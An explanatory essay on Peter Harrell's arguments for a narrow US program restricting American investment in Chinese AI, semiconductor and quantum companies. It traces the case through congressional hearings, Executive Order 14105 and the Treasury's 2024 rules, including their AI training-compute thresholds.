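# Peter Harrell on restricting US investment in Chinese AI, semiconductor and quantum firms

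## Harrell's early case for a small program, up to February 2023

Outbound investment screening means that a government restricts the investments its people and firms make abroad, or requires investors to report them. The United States has long reviewed foreign investment coming in, but it had no general program for American investment going out until 2023. The program it then adopted for China bans some defined types of deals in a few technologies and requires investors to report others, but does not review each deal on its merits. Peter Harrell, a lawyer and former sanctions official, argued for such a program inside the White House and then outside it, and he wanted a small one from the start.

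Harrell was senior director for international economics at the White House from January 2021 through 2022, with a joint appointment to the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. According to a short biography by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Peter Harrell* (2024), he later became a nonresident fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and also advises companies and investors as an attorney. Before leaving government, he helped prepare what became Executive Order 14105, President Biden's August 2023 order on investment in Chinese technology, which he later defended.

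### What existing law reached

In 2022, several bodies of law were relevant to an American venture fund buying a stake in a private Chinese chip-design start-up, but none was well suited to such a deal.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews investment coming into the country. Thomas Feddo, who oversaw CFIUS at the Treasury and carried out its 2018 overhaul, described its reach at a House Financial Services Committee hearing, *Combatting the Economic Threat from China* (2023). CFIUS can examine a foreign purchase of control over a US business, and some smaller stakes in businesses that hold sensitive personal data, critical technology or critical infrastructure. It also covers some land near military sites. It does not cover American investment in Chinese firms.

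Export controls govern the sending of goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. They could stop the fund's partners from handing over a restricted chip design, but with some exceptions they do not restrict financing. Sarah Bauerle Danzman and Emily Kilcrease noted in the Atlantic Council's *Sand in the Silicon* (2022) that the rules forbid Americans to support a foreign military intelligence service, and that support includes financing. A chip start-up would rarely count as such a service. Richard Ashooh, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, told the 2023 hearing that US money could still finance technology that the controls restrict.

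The Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial complex companies, the CMIC list, does restrict investment, since Americans may not buy the publicly traded securities of the companies on it. President Trump created the ban in 2020, and President Biden extended it to surveillance firms in 2021. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer who had worked on economic policy in the Trump White House, pointed out at the hearing that the ban leaves out venture capital, private equity and debt, and covers only the defence and surveillance sectors. Representative Patrick McHenry (2022) observed in a letter to the White House that several companies on the list were not public companies.

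Full blocking sanctions would have stopped the deal, because they freeze a company's US assets and bar nearly all dealings with it, including private investment. But the Treasury has to name the company first, and the sanctions restrict far more than investment. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease also warned that overusing such sanctions gives China and Russia more reason to build alternatives to the dollar system.

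So an American company might be unable to sell a Chinese chipmaker an advanced machine but still be free to buy a stake in a Chinese company trying to build the same machine. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $52 billion for the US chip industry, narrowed this gap a little. It restricted investment in China by chipmakers that took its money, but not by venture funds.

There are two basic ways to close such a gap. An entity-based approach restricts dealings only with companies the government has named on a list. A sector-based approach restricts investment in every firm that does a defined kind of work. Investors can check a list in minutes, but a new start-up stays off it until officials notice the company. A sector rule covers the start-up from its first day, but investors have to work out whether the definition fits.

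China's policy of military-civil fusion makes the choice harder. The policy is meant to make civilian companies, universities and research serve military aims, so a firm with no visible military business may still be useful to the military. That weakens any list based on known military suppliers. It also leaves a sector rule with no obvious limit, since much civilian technology has some military use.

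### The broad bill that Congress dropped

Harrell insisted on a small program after a broader proposal had failed in Congress. The National Critical Capabilities Defense Act, which Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn championed, would have set up a government committee to review American investments abroad that affected critical supply chains. The American Action Forum recounted that the House passed a version as part of a larger competition bill, but the Senate's bill left it out. Negotiators then dropped it from the CHIPS and Science Act.

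Critics usually complained that the bill was too broad. Feddo said it left key terms undefined and gave the executive branch wide latitude. A speaker at an Atlantic Council panel in January 2022 expected companies to treat its mandatory notification largely as a ban. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease raised a different objection that would apply even to a narrower bill. They argued that much of the supply chain had already moved offshore, and that blocking the next factory from leaving would not make it profitable to run in the United States, though subsidies could. They wanted outbound controls to be used only to slow China's development of its own sensitive technology.

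Some Republicans disliked the whole idea. In *Opening Statement*, Senator Pat Toomey (2022) called it "peculiar" to respond to China by adopting some of the Chinese government's strategies.

### Harrell's remarks in September 2022

The White House was meanwhile working on an executive order. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had already spoken of investment that could "circumvent the spirit of export controls", a remark the Atlantic Council quoted when it announced its January panel. On 14 September 2022 Harrell, still in office, spoke at the launch of the Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease paper.

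Harrell said controls should be "narrowly focused", fill specific gaps in existing law and apply "only to specific sectors with clear national security risks" (Magnier 2022, *Tight focus is key as US hones policy to curb outbound China*). He added that the US could learn from Taiwan and South Korea, which already restricted some investment in China.

Harrell reasoned that certain investments in foreign competitors might undercut two existing government policies, subsidies for domestic chip production and limits on the sale of advanced chips and tools to China. He raised this as something to consider, and said the administration had made no final decision on a program or on which investors it would cover. He also told businesses that the government should concentrate on "a handful of areas" and that the rules would hardly matter to investors outside them, according to a Reuters report carried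 by the Inquirer, *U.S. investments in foreign chip firms a potential concern, White House says* (2022).

The paper launched that day also favored narrow controls, but proposed introducing them in two phases. The government would first require notice of a broad range of outbound investments and widen the CMIC list. It would then add compulsory screening of "smart money", meaning investment that brings expertise with it, going into Chinese chip design, manufacturing, design software and equipment. Even then, according to the paper, controls could only slow China's progress.

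McHenry, then the senior Republican on the House Financial Services Committee, answered the White House plans in a letter on 3 October. He wanted Congress to write any program and feared that the president would instead use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. He cited Harrell as having himself argued that the act was prone to overuse.

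In the rest of the letter, McHenry argued that cutting off American investment would hardly leave Chinese companies short of cash, because China held $3 trillion in reserves and earned nearly $10 billion a day from exports. If the worry was the advice that investors give, he wrote, China could buy that elsewhere. He thought CFIUS was a strange model for restricting investment, because it had approved virtually every deal it reviewed in 2021. He also objected to using sectors as a legal test, because they tend to expand and even a careful definition can miss technology that doesn't belong to any one sector.

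The point about reserves is a good argument against any program that aims to deprive Chinese firms of funds. It is a weaker objection to Harrell's September position, because he was concerned about a few investments that, whatever their size, might cancel out export controls. But to support that position he had to explain what American investors provide that Chinese money does not, and he did so at length only when he defended the August 2023 order.

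### The February 2023 testimony

By February 2023 McHenry chaired the committee, and Harrell, who had left government, was one of five witnesses at its first full hearing of the new Congress. His written statement, *Testimony for the House Financial Services Committee* (Harrell, 2023), had about three paragraphs on outbound investment and also covered data security, tariffs, the debt limit and many other topics.

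Harrell's proposals were part of a strategy that rejected complete decoupling from China. He wrote that a broad decoupling would be "extraordinarily expensive" for both countries. He considered much American investment in China benign and was glad to see farmers and consumer companies prosper from sales there. But he argued that investment in certain sectors could help Chinese innovation at American expense and make US supply chains less resilient. He conceded that the government largely lacked a full or detailed understanding of US investments in China.

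Harrell used semiconductors as his example. The US government was spending billions on its own chip industry and restricting exports to China's, yet no tool "clearly" gave it authority to review an American company's investment in a Chinese firm developing chip designs or chipmaking tools. The word "clearly" is fair, because blocking sanctions could stop such an investment, but only by naming the firm and cutting off nearly all other dealings with it too. The example establishes a gap in the law, but Harrell cited no actual deal that the gap had allowed and did not estimate how many there had been.

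Harrell called a review program a complex undertaking that risked unintended consequences, so he wanted to start small and build over time, as the United States had done with CFIUS in the 1980s. He thought the government should be able to require disclosure of investments in narrow categories of critical Chinese technology and supply chain sectors, and to limit or block the "small number of transactions" likely to raise serious security risks.

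This recommendation is in some tension with the concession before it. If the government does not know what Americans have invested in, it cannot be sure that the dangerous deals are few. Disclosure would help, but if it covers only narrow categories, officials learn only about those categories. The broad notice that Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease proposed would have given officials more information, but put a heavier burden on investors whose deals were harmless.

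CFIUS is a precedent for learning on a limited scale, but also for growth. McHenry had pointed out in his letter that the 1975 order behind CFIUS provided for nothing like the present body, which Congress built up through a series of later laws. In his own testimony, Harrell asked for CFIUS to grow again, with clearer power over new Chinese-owned operations in the United States and more power over companies important to civilian supply chains. That request could be cited as evidence that a small outbound program would not stay small.

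The words "supply chain sectors" matter for the same reason. They cover more than the August 2023 order, which was limited to semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and they revive the aim that Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease thought investment controls could not serve. Harrell's opening statement to the committee was narrower. It asked for a mechanism to review a small number of investments that could build up Chinese technology and undermine national security, and did not mention supply chains in that connection. Representative Maxine Waters told him that earlier witnesses wanted a review not strictly limited to national security, and asked about the merits of a review panel. He repeated the chip example and called for a "narrowly-targeted regime".

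Harrell went further on one point when Representative Steven Horsford asked about more restrictions on investment in Chinese firms. He recommended expanding the list of Chinese military and surveillance companies to include other kinds of firms that posed specific security risks. He wanted this alongside a targeted review of private investments, so in early 2023 he supported both naming companies and restricting sectors.

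### The case against a new program

Feddo, who had run the agency that Harrell was using as a model, made the fullest opposing case. He thought the problem was still too poorly defined for anyone to design a solution. Congress had held roughly half a dozen hearings before it overhauled CFIUS in 2018, and implementing the changes took two intensive years, even with existing staff and procedures that an outbound program would lack. He feared that such a program might disrupt capital flows in unpredictable ways and make foreigners wary of investing in the United States if doing so brought them under American jurisdiction. As far as he knew, only Taiwan and South Korea had anything similar, and their economies were tiny by comparison. He also did not expect a later Congress to abolish a committee once it existed.

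Starting small eases some of these concerns, because a program limited to a few kinds of deal needs fewer staff and disturbs less capital. It does not address the worry about permanence or Willems's point that allies can supply much of the same capital. Willems nonetheless accepted the core of Harrell's argument, saying that if a technology was too sensitive to export to China, American companies should not be financing China's development of it.

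Feddo did not dispute that there was a security risk, or that a gap might need closing. He preferred to close it with sanctions and export controls, and praised Representative Andy Barr's bill to impose Treasury sanctions on Chinese military and surveillance companies. He said a list would be nimble and would make clear to private investors what was off limits. Other exchanges that day showed how much upkeep a list needs. Eric Lorber, a former Treasury sanctions adviser, said that list-based sanctions require constant vigilance against evasion, and Representative Scott Fitzgerald complained that parents and subsidiaries of companies already on the CMIC list still appeared in the stock indices that American funds follow. Harrell's example, a Chinese firm still trying to develop its first chipmaking tools, would be harder for a list to catch, because the Treasury would have to identify the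 firm before investors did.

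## The August 2023 order and Harrell's argument that money carries expertise

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023. Two days later Harrell, who had helped prepare it, explained it on a public panel. In January 2024 he defended it at more length before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He based much of his case on the claim that American investors give young Chinese technology companies help that they don't get from Chinese money alone.

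### What the order did

The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). It applies to semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence, but covers only the technologies in those sectors that the Treasury considers critical to a country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The main text refers to "countries of concern", but the annex names only China, according to the legal summary *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment in National Security Technologies*.

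The order divides investments into prohibited transactions, which US persons may not make, and notifiable transactions, which they must report to the Treasury. The ban covers technologies that pose a "particularly acute" threat because they could significantly advance China's military or spying capabilities, while the reporting requirement covers technologies that may contribute to the threat. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

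Biden left it to the Treasury to decide which deals belong in which group, in consultation with the Commerce Department and after public comment. So no investment became illegal in August 2023. The Treasury published an outline of possible rules the same day as the order, with more than eighty questions for the public, as Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* recounted. Once the rules were in force, the Treasury could undo a prohibited deal or make the investor sell the stake. It could also exempt a deal in the national interest.

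The order also requires the Treasury to consider, within a year of the rules taking effect, whether to add or remove technologies inside the three sectors. The Treasury must report to the president at least once a year and may recommend new sectors or countries. Rhodium, a research firm that tracks investment in China, expected the scope to expand over time. Gradual expansion fits Harrell's advice to start small and build, though it is also what critics of a small program had feared.

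Biden declared a national emergency and issued the order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as McHenry had predicted in 2022. McHenry had cited Harrell on the overuse of that act. Harrell still supported the order, but he urged Congress to give the program a permanent legal basis.

### The $20 million investment

The order's preamble includes a short version of the argument about expertise, listing "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investment: greater standing, help with management, networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and easier access to further financing. Bauerle Danzman (2022) had already told senators that venture capital and direct investment could bring Chinese firms benefits of this kind, which export controls do not stop.

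Harrell developed the argument that money carries expertise on a panel on 11 August 2023, which Jin wrote up in *Event Summary* for the Institute for China-America Studies. He said the order was aimed mainly at American money going into early- and mid-stage companies, where investors take an active part, and much less at shares in large public companies. Early-stage American investors know how to bring a product to market and grow a small company. Harrell thought this expertise was hard to replace, even for a Chinese company with plenty of other capital.

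The fullest account is in the record of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's January 2024 hearing, *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024). The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, and its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, were sponsoring a bill to write a similar program into law. The only other witness to appear was Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under President Trump, who wanted wider restrictions than Harrell did. Neither witness opposed the program, so the objections came from members of Congress.

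Meeks asked how the order closed the gaps in existing law, and Harrell answered by expanding his 2023 chip example into a hypothetical. After the United States restricted exports of tools and designs for high-end chips in October 2022, China tried to develop its own. An American venture capitalist could still put $20 million into a Chinese start-up building one of the restricted tools, then help it recruit talent and make industry contacts. Harrell said that "none of that expertise is technology", so export controls do not cover it.

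Later in the hearing he added that an American investor might introduce the start-up to customers, advise it on how to enter a market, and put experienced people on its board.

This is persuasive as an account of the law. Advice on hiring a sales director is not a chip design, and nobody at the hearing showed that export controls could stop it. The hypothetical also explains why investors would help, because they own part of the company and make money if it succeeds. Representative Brad Sherman gave a real parallel. When American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets, they and their insurers had an interest in the rockets not blowing up, so they gave China good technical advice and the rockets improved. But that advice was technical, and Harrell was talking about business help. It is harder to say whether business help makes a difference to a company whose main problem is building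 a very difficult machine, and the hypothetical cannot settle that.

Harrell's real example was SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance technology company that attracted American investment as early as 2017. He said the US government did not understand until 2019 that SenseTime was taking part in surveillance in Xinjiang, where China has carried out mass repression of the Uyghurs. The government then imposed export controls on the company.

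A list would have left investors free to fund SenseTime for about two years. A rule covering facial recognition could have applied from the start if officials had written it by 2017. They would have needed to foresee that the technology was dangerous, but they wouldn't have had to single out the company. The dates alone don't show how much SenseTime gained from its American investors, or whether it would have built the same products without them.

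### China's own money

Sherman said China was earning about a third of a trillion dollars a year from its trade surplus with the United States, and "if it is a good investment, the Chinese have $20 million." He doubted the United States could keep capital from such a company but thought it could do something about know-how. He therefore wanted to outlaw the kinds of investment that come with advice and contacts.

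Sherman then moved on to the tax treatment of investments in China, and Harrell did not answer his objection. Representative Cory Mills later raised it again, asking what American investors brought besides money, and Harrell replied with the points about customers, management and market entry. Harrell and Sherman both thought the advice mattered more than the money.

Representative French Hill asked why another layer of investment limits would work better than the CMIC list. Hikvision's revenues had risen 30 percent since it went on the list, he said, and China Mobile's share price was up 67 percent. Harrell answered that the two measures had different goals. The list was meant to keep Americans from funding known military suppliers, though he allowed that those companies might be able to raise the money in China. The order was meant for early-stage companies.

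This concession narrows the argument. Harrell needed to show that young companies in these three sectors got something from Americans that they could not easily get from anyone else, not that China was short of capital. McHenry had already suggested in 2022 that China could buy investment advice elsewhere, and Harrell's evidence on that point consisted of examples of individual companies.

When Representative Rich McCormick asked whether a ban 15 years earlier would have slowed China, Harrell said it was hard to know. He nonetheless called early American investment "absolutely essential" to the growth of companies such as SenseTime and ByteDance, and thought a tailored program would probably have left China with a less developed high-tech industry. He cited nothing that supports a claim as strong as "absolutely essential". ByteDance is also an awkward example, because it is best known for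 TikTok, a video app, and the order covers AI only where it is critical to military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities.

Pottinger also cited 4Paradigm, an AI company with early funding from Goldman Sachs and Sequoia Capital, which had reportedly sold software for battalion command decisions to the Chinese military. Another of his examples was Biren, a chip designer backed by American venture firms that hoped to compete with Nvidia in China. These companies are much closer to what the order was meant to cover. The examples show that American money reached firms of military interest, but they don't show that the firms depended on it.

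### How much the Americans put in

McCormick said that US investors in 58 deals in China's semiconductor industry over the last three years represented roughly 17 percent of all investments in Chinese artificial intelligence. He combined two different counts. The 17 percent comes from a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy group at Georgetown University, and is unrelated to the chip deals. The Reuters journalist Alper described the study before the order came out, in *U.S. investors have plowed billions into China's AI sector, report shows*.

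CSET counted investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. At least one American investor took part in 401 of them, about 17 percent, regardless of how much of the money was American. Together those 401 deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of everything that Chinese AI companies raised in the period. That total includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals, so Americans contributed an unknown part of the 37 percent.

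A count of deals may be the better measure for Harrell's purposes. If the main concern is advice and contacts, an American investor with a small stake and a board seat could matter more than the size of the investment suggests. But the count doesn't distinguish that investor from one who provided only money, or surveillance companies from those making warehouse robots.

This investment had already fallen sharply by the time of the order. Rhodium found that American venture capital investment in China fell about 91 percent, from a peak of $14.4 billion in 2018, when there were a handful of very large deals, to about $1.3 billion in 2022, the lowest in ten years. Direct investment, such as building factories or buying companies, fell less, from an average of $14 billion a year between 2005 and 2018 to $8.2 billion in 2022. The investors who stayed were increasingly avoiding semiconductors and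 quantum computing, and much of the venture money of the previous five years had gone to biotechnology and consumer companies.

No member asked Harrell about this decline. It makes the $20 million investor seem more typical of 2017 than of 2023 and suggests that the order would block few deals. But Rhodium attributed the decline in venture funding to friction between the two countries and growing scrutiny from regulators. Investors who left because they expected trouble might have returned if none came, and a formal rule makes that less likely. The order may therefore have been more useful for discouraging investors from returning than for stopping current investment.

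Rhodium also noticed that some American investors had separated their China operations from the rest of their business. This weakens the claim that their expertise is hard to replace. If a venture firm's China partners set up on their own, they presumably keep what they know about hiring, customers and running a start-up, so a good part of the help would still be available in China after the American investors left.

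Figures for later years are consistent with this. In May 2024, Bauerle Danzman told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the United States was still the main overseas investor in China, mostly through venture capital, but that the flows had declined substantially (*Statement for the Record*, 2024). In February, a House panel had reported on American firms that backed Chinese companies it considered problematic. Qualcomm, one of the American firms, replied that it accounted for less than 2 percent of the investments discussed (Export Compliance Daily, *US Firms Backed 'Problematic' Chinese Companies, House Panel Says*, 2024).

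The most useful figure would be the amount of American investment that did harm. Representative Madeleine Dean asked Harrell whether anyone had calculated it, and he said he knew of no public total. While he was in government, the administration had compiled a long, detailed catalogue of investments that it believed had later caused harm, but he was still bound by confidentiality. SenseTime was one of the few cases he could discuss.

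Such a catalogue quite plausibly existed and was persuasive, but nobody outside the government could check how many deals it contained, what counted as harm, or how its compilers decided that an American investor had made the difference. The order does not require the Treasury to publish its findings about individual deals. The annual assessment goes to the president, and the Treasury may report to Congress on the emergency. The economist Scissors (2024), who thought restrictions were overdue, told the same commission that the United States "falls far short of good information" on outbound investment. He supported acting anyway, which is roughly Harrell's position too.

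### Free markets and the cost to American industry

In his opening statement, Harrell answered people who thought the restrictions betrayed American free-market principles and would weaken American influence over Chinese companies. He said the United States had tried since the 1990s to use trade and investment to make China more like itself, and that this had not worked under Xi Jinping. In strategic sectors, he said, the Chinese state tells companies what to do, whatever their American shareholders think. He did not want to cut most economic ties, but he thought the government had a legitimate reason to regulate American investment where there was a "pattern and practice" of it helping China develop critical technologies.

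Harrell believed that American investors were important enough to make a Chinese company succeed but too weak to influence its conduct. These claims are compatible, because a board member can find a company its first big customer and still have no say when the police ask for its software. The reply deals well with lost influence. It is weaker on principle, because the government ought to demonstrate a "pattern and practice" before it restricts what people do with their money, and the main evidence was in the confidential catalogue.

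On the cost to American companies, Representative Nathaniel Moran asked what had happened in South Korea and Taiwan, the two precedents Harrell had mentioned in 2022. Harrell said the Biden administration had studied both. Each had imposed fairly narrow limits to keep its chip companies from putting their most advanced technology in China. He said the costs had been "quite limited" and that both still had some of the world's most successful semiconductor companies.

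The Korean and Taiwanese precedent shows that a government can restrict this kind of investment without ruining its chip industry. It is weaker evidence that the American order would have similarly low costs because, as Harrell himself noted, the Korean and Taiwanese limits applied only to the most advanced technology, and he thought the United States needed something broader. The purposes also differed. Korea and Taiwan wanted to stop their own manufacturers from moving advanced production to China, while Harrell was mostly worried about financiers helping Chinese companies that did not yet have such technology.

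A better reason to expect low costs is that so little American venture money was still going in. The costs might instead fall on companies that had to work out whether the rules applied to them. Rhodium warned that the draft definitions might require multinational technology companies to check which of their staff and partners counted as US persons or as covered Chinese ones. Representative Warren Davidson feared a burden on small businesses and compared the program to rules on conflict minerals, which had required him to vouch for metal whose origin he couldn't trace. Harrell replied that an investor is in a different position, because a company putting money into Chinese AI presumably knows it is doing so. That is fair for a venture fund backing an AI start-up, but less so for an industrial company whose Chinese partner also does a little chip design.

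### Whether allies would fill the gap

Even if Chinese investors could not easily replace American ones, European or Japanese investors might. Representative Andy Barr got Pottinger to agree that a limit on American investment would not restrain other foreign investors unless the United States built a coalition. Barr preferred full blocking sanctions, which put more pressure on foreign investors as well.

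Harrell answered that the United States should act first and bring its allies along. He credited American diplomacy for a May 2023 statement by the G7, a group of large advanced economies, which recognized that measures on outbound investment could be important alongside existing controls. He told the committee that the European Union had begun a regulatory process and would need "a bit of time", but that he was optimistic. According to Jin, he had been more specific on the August panel, saying that the administration hoped allies would regulate their own investment in China, ideally within 6 to 18 months.

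There were reasons for doubt from the start. Rhodium reported stiff resistance among EU member states, and German industry argued for getting more involved in the Chinese market to stay competitive. European direct investment in China was then nearly the same as American investment.

In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021, and report in full by the middle of 2026. The choice of the same three technologies suggests that the American order had some influence. But the recommendation was not binding, and it asked member states to collect information, not to ban deals. When Harrell's 18 months ran out in February 2025, the EU had taken up the subject but had not adopted anything like the American restrictions. Taiwan and South Korea already had limits before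 the United States acted, so they cannot count as followers.

The slow response hurts Harrell's case less because Europeans were not large investors in Chinese AI. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found that European investors took part in 3.7 percent of investments in Chinese AI from 2017 to 2022. That isn't strictly comparable with CSET's 17 percent, which covers slightly different years, but it suggests that Europeans would have had to become much more active to replace the Americans, and Chinese investors were more likely to do so.

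Allied rules would also have made the American ones easier to enforce. Harrell said in August 2023 that if other countries regulated their own investors, the United States would not need to apply its rules far beyond its territory. Rhodium warned that if allies did not adopt such rules, Washington might be tempted to extend its own controls to foreign companies.

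## The Treasury rules: which AI is covered and what is left out

Executive Order 14105, issued on 9 August 2023, left the Treasury to decide which investments to ban. The Treasury published an outline the same day, draft rules on 21 June 2024 and a final rule on 28 October 2024. The final rule took effect on 2 January 2025, almost seventeen months after the order.

The Treasury received 60 letters about its outline and more than 40 about the draft, according to the final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). Most commenters on the outline asked for clear definitions and a targeted program. One later commenter wanted to bar companies that threaten national security from American capital markets altogether. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that some business groups liked the tailored approach but feared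 that foreign firms would take any business American firms lost in China.

### What the rules ban and what investors must report

The final rule kept the basic structure of the draft:

| Sector | Banned | Reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Chip-design software; certain manufacturing and advanced packaging tools; certain advanced chips; supercomputers | Design, manufacture or packaging of other chips |
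| Quantum technology | Quantum computers and their critical components; certain sensors; quantum networks and communication systems | Nothing |
| AI | Systems for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use; models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences | Systems for some other sensitive uses, such as cybersecurity and robot control; other models trained with more than 10²³ operations |

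In Harrell's $20 million hypothetical, a start-up was trying to build a restricted chipmaking tool. The Treasury rules would now ban US investment in that start-up if its tool is one of the types they define.

Harrell also valued the reporting requirement. He told Representative Brad Schneider in January 2024 that a sector rule could make an investor tell the government about a start-up officials had never heard of. Some chip and AI deals must be reported, but quantum deals are either banned or exempt from reporting, so officials learn nothing about the quantum firms just outside the ban.

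The rules apply to purchases of shares, some loans that convert into shares, joint ventures and new operations in China. They cover deals with companies that are based in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or are at least half Chinese-owned. A company based elsewhere can also count if more than half of its revenue, or of another key financial measure, comes from a Chinese firm doing the listed work.

Investors have to apply these rules themselves. They have 30 days after completing a reportable deal to send the Treasury details of the investment, the technology and the Chinese firm. The Treasury can treat investors as knowing what they would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", so ignorance is a limited defence. The standard also covers facts that are very likely to arise later, which matters when a start-up is raising money for its first large training run. Violators face civil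 fines or, in serious cases, prosecution.

Harrell favoured flat bans over reviewing each deal. At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024), held on 23 May, he contrasted the Treasury's plan with CFIUS, which judges each case on its merits. He had sat on CFIUS and said that each review took enormous resources, even when officials already knew they would not want the deal. He thought the government should also consider a few flat bans on Chinese investment in the United States, but warned that they would need a tight definition. Bans on outbound investment need one too, because they pass work from officials to investors, who can do it only if they can tell what the ban covers.

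### Harrell's test for AI

AI was the hardest of the three sectors to define. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in January 2024, Representative Kathy Manning asked Harrell how the program should treat different kinds of AI research. He said that defining AI had been "one of the most complicated" questions when he worked on the order, because the administration did not want to stop a Chinese hotel from having a customer service chatbot.

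Harrell proposed covering AI applications with clear military or other harmful effects, such as facial recognition and other surveillance tools. He also proposed covering advanced general models and gave "ChatGPT-3, ChatGPT-4" as examples, evidently meaning OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. He reasoned that if China could develop the general models, it could then develop the applications.

The Treasury's August 2023 outline defined AI mainly by its intended use. The June 2024 draft added thresholds for training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), so the final rule has both parts of Harrell's test. Harrell helped prepare the order, so this match is not independent support for his view.

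Others at the two hearings doubted that anyone could define AI well enough. Representative French Hill said AI was part of everything people do and asked whether investors would need an army of lawyers. Pottinger, who supported sector rules, agreed that AI was "not clear-cut". Harrell was more confident, telling McCaul that companies already understood the technical definitions in export controls and would understand similar ones for investment.

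Giovanna Cinelli, a national security lawyer on Harrell's panel in May, thought this was true only of semiconductors. She told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that quantum technology and AI had no settled definitions and that vague rules would be open to legal challenge. She suggested using performance measures or thresholds. She also showed that a definition based on the type of technology could go wrong, because AI that improves clinical trials is good for public health, but similar work could help someone design a virus.

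The compute thresholds answer part of her criticism. An investor can ask a company how many operations it used, and the lower limit for biological data is aimed at models like those in her example. The half of the test that depends on use still requires judgement. A military targeting system is easy to classify, but facial recognition software might unlock phones or help the police follow people, and the investor has to find out which the developer intends.

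### GPT-3, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

Harrell gave no compute figures for the models he named, but we can estimate their training compute and compare it with the Treasury's thresholds. A common method multiplies a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token.

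OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI has not published the figures for GPT-4, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵. That is twice the ban threshold, so if the estimate is more than double the true figure, GPT-4 would fall below the threshold and be only reportable. An investor with access to a company's records can make a more accurate estimate than an outsider, but has to trust what the company provides.

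The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, a week before the rules took effect. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the rules would have banned American investment in a Chinese company that had built GPT-4. An investor in a company with a model like GPT-3 or DeepSeek-V3 would only have to report the deal, unless the rules banned it for another reason, such as the company also building AI for military use.

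This fits Harrell's test fairly well for the two American models. He wanted the program to focus on both, but did not say that it should ban investment in both. The fit is worse for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as a later version of GPT-4 on many standard tests, but it used roughly a sixth of the compute estimated for the original GPT-4, well below the ban's compute threshold.

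The reporting threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers some ordinary models. A model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, passes 10²³ operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The rules don't cover Harrell's hotel chatbot if it is a simple program, but an investor in a start-up that trained its own small language model for hotels might have to report the investment.

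A fixed threshold weakens as training becomes more efficient. Better data, model designs and training methods keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that first took 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 6 × 10²³ after two years. After three years it would take slightly less than 10²³, and an investor would not even have to report the deal. Progress is unlikely to be that regular, but a ban that would have covered a model with GPT-4's abilities in 2023 may not cover one trained in 2026.

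The Treasury could lower the threshold, but that would ban investment in more models that are harmless. Harrell had told the commission that repeated revision was a strength of the semiconductor export controls, because officials could start narrowly and close gaps as they found them. The same reasoning supports revising the compute figures, perhaps every year.

No threshold would have made much difference to DeepSeek-V3, because a Chinese hedge fund financed DeepSeek and there was no American venture investor to ban. DeepSeek's success is hard to reconcile with the idea that American investors' expertise is difficult to replace, though Harrell's argument doesn't require every Chinese success to depend on Americans.

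### Public securities and index funds

The largest gap in the rules is a deliberate exemption for publicly traded securities and for shares in index funds and mutual funds, as long as the investor gets no more than the standard protections for a minority shareholder. An American can therefore buy shares in a listed Chinese company that trains models above the ban threshold, unless the CMIC list or another measure forbids it.

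The exemption for people who invest through funds follows from the argument that investors bring expertise as well as money. The Treasury said it had focused on investments likely to bring both capital and less tangible benefits. Someone who owns part of a Chinese technology company through a retirement fund does not help it recruit engineers. The exemption also spares millions of small investors from checking what every company in a fund does.

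Scissors (2024), in *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing*, objected that American investment of this kind undermined taxpayer subsidies for the US chip industry. He wanted the program to cover portfolio investment, meaning securities held without control, because "that's where the money has been". In a submission to the same hearing, Bauerle Danzman put more weight on venture capital. Which kind of investment matters more depends on the program's purpose. Scissors's approach makes sense if the program is meant to stop Americans from funding Chinese technology, and the Treasury's exemption makes sense if it is meant to stop them from advising the firms that develop it.

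Representative Andy Barr told Harrell and Pottinger in January 2024 that McCaul and Meeks's bill would let Americans keep trading the shares of companies whose work Congress considered dangerous. The bill exempted public securities, index funds, mutual funds and venture capital funds. Barr preferred full blocking sanctions, which would stop the trading. Most of his objection also applies to the Treasury rules.

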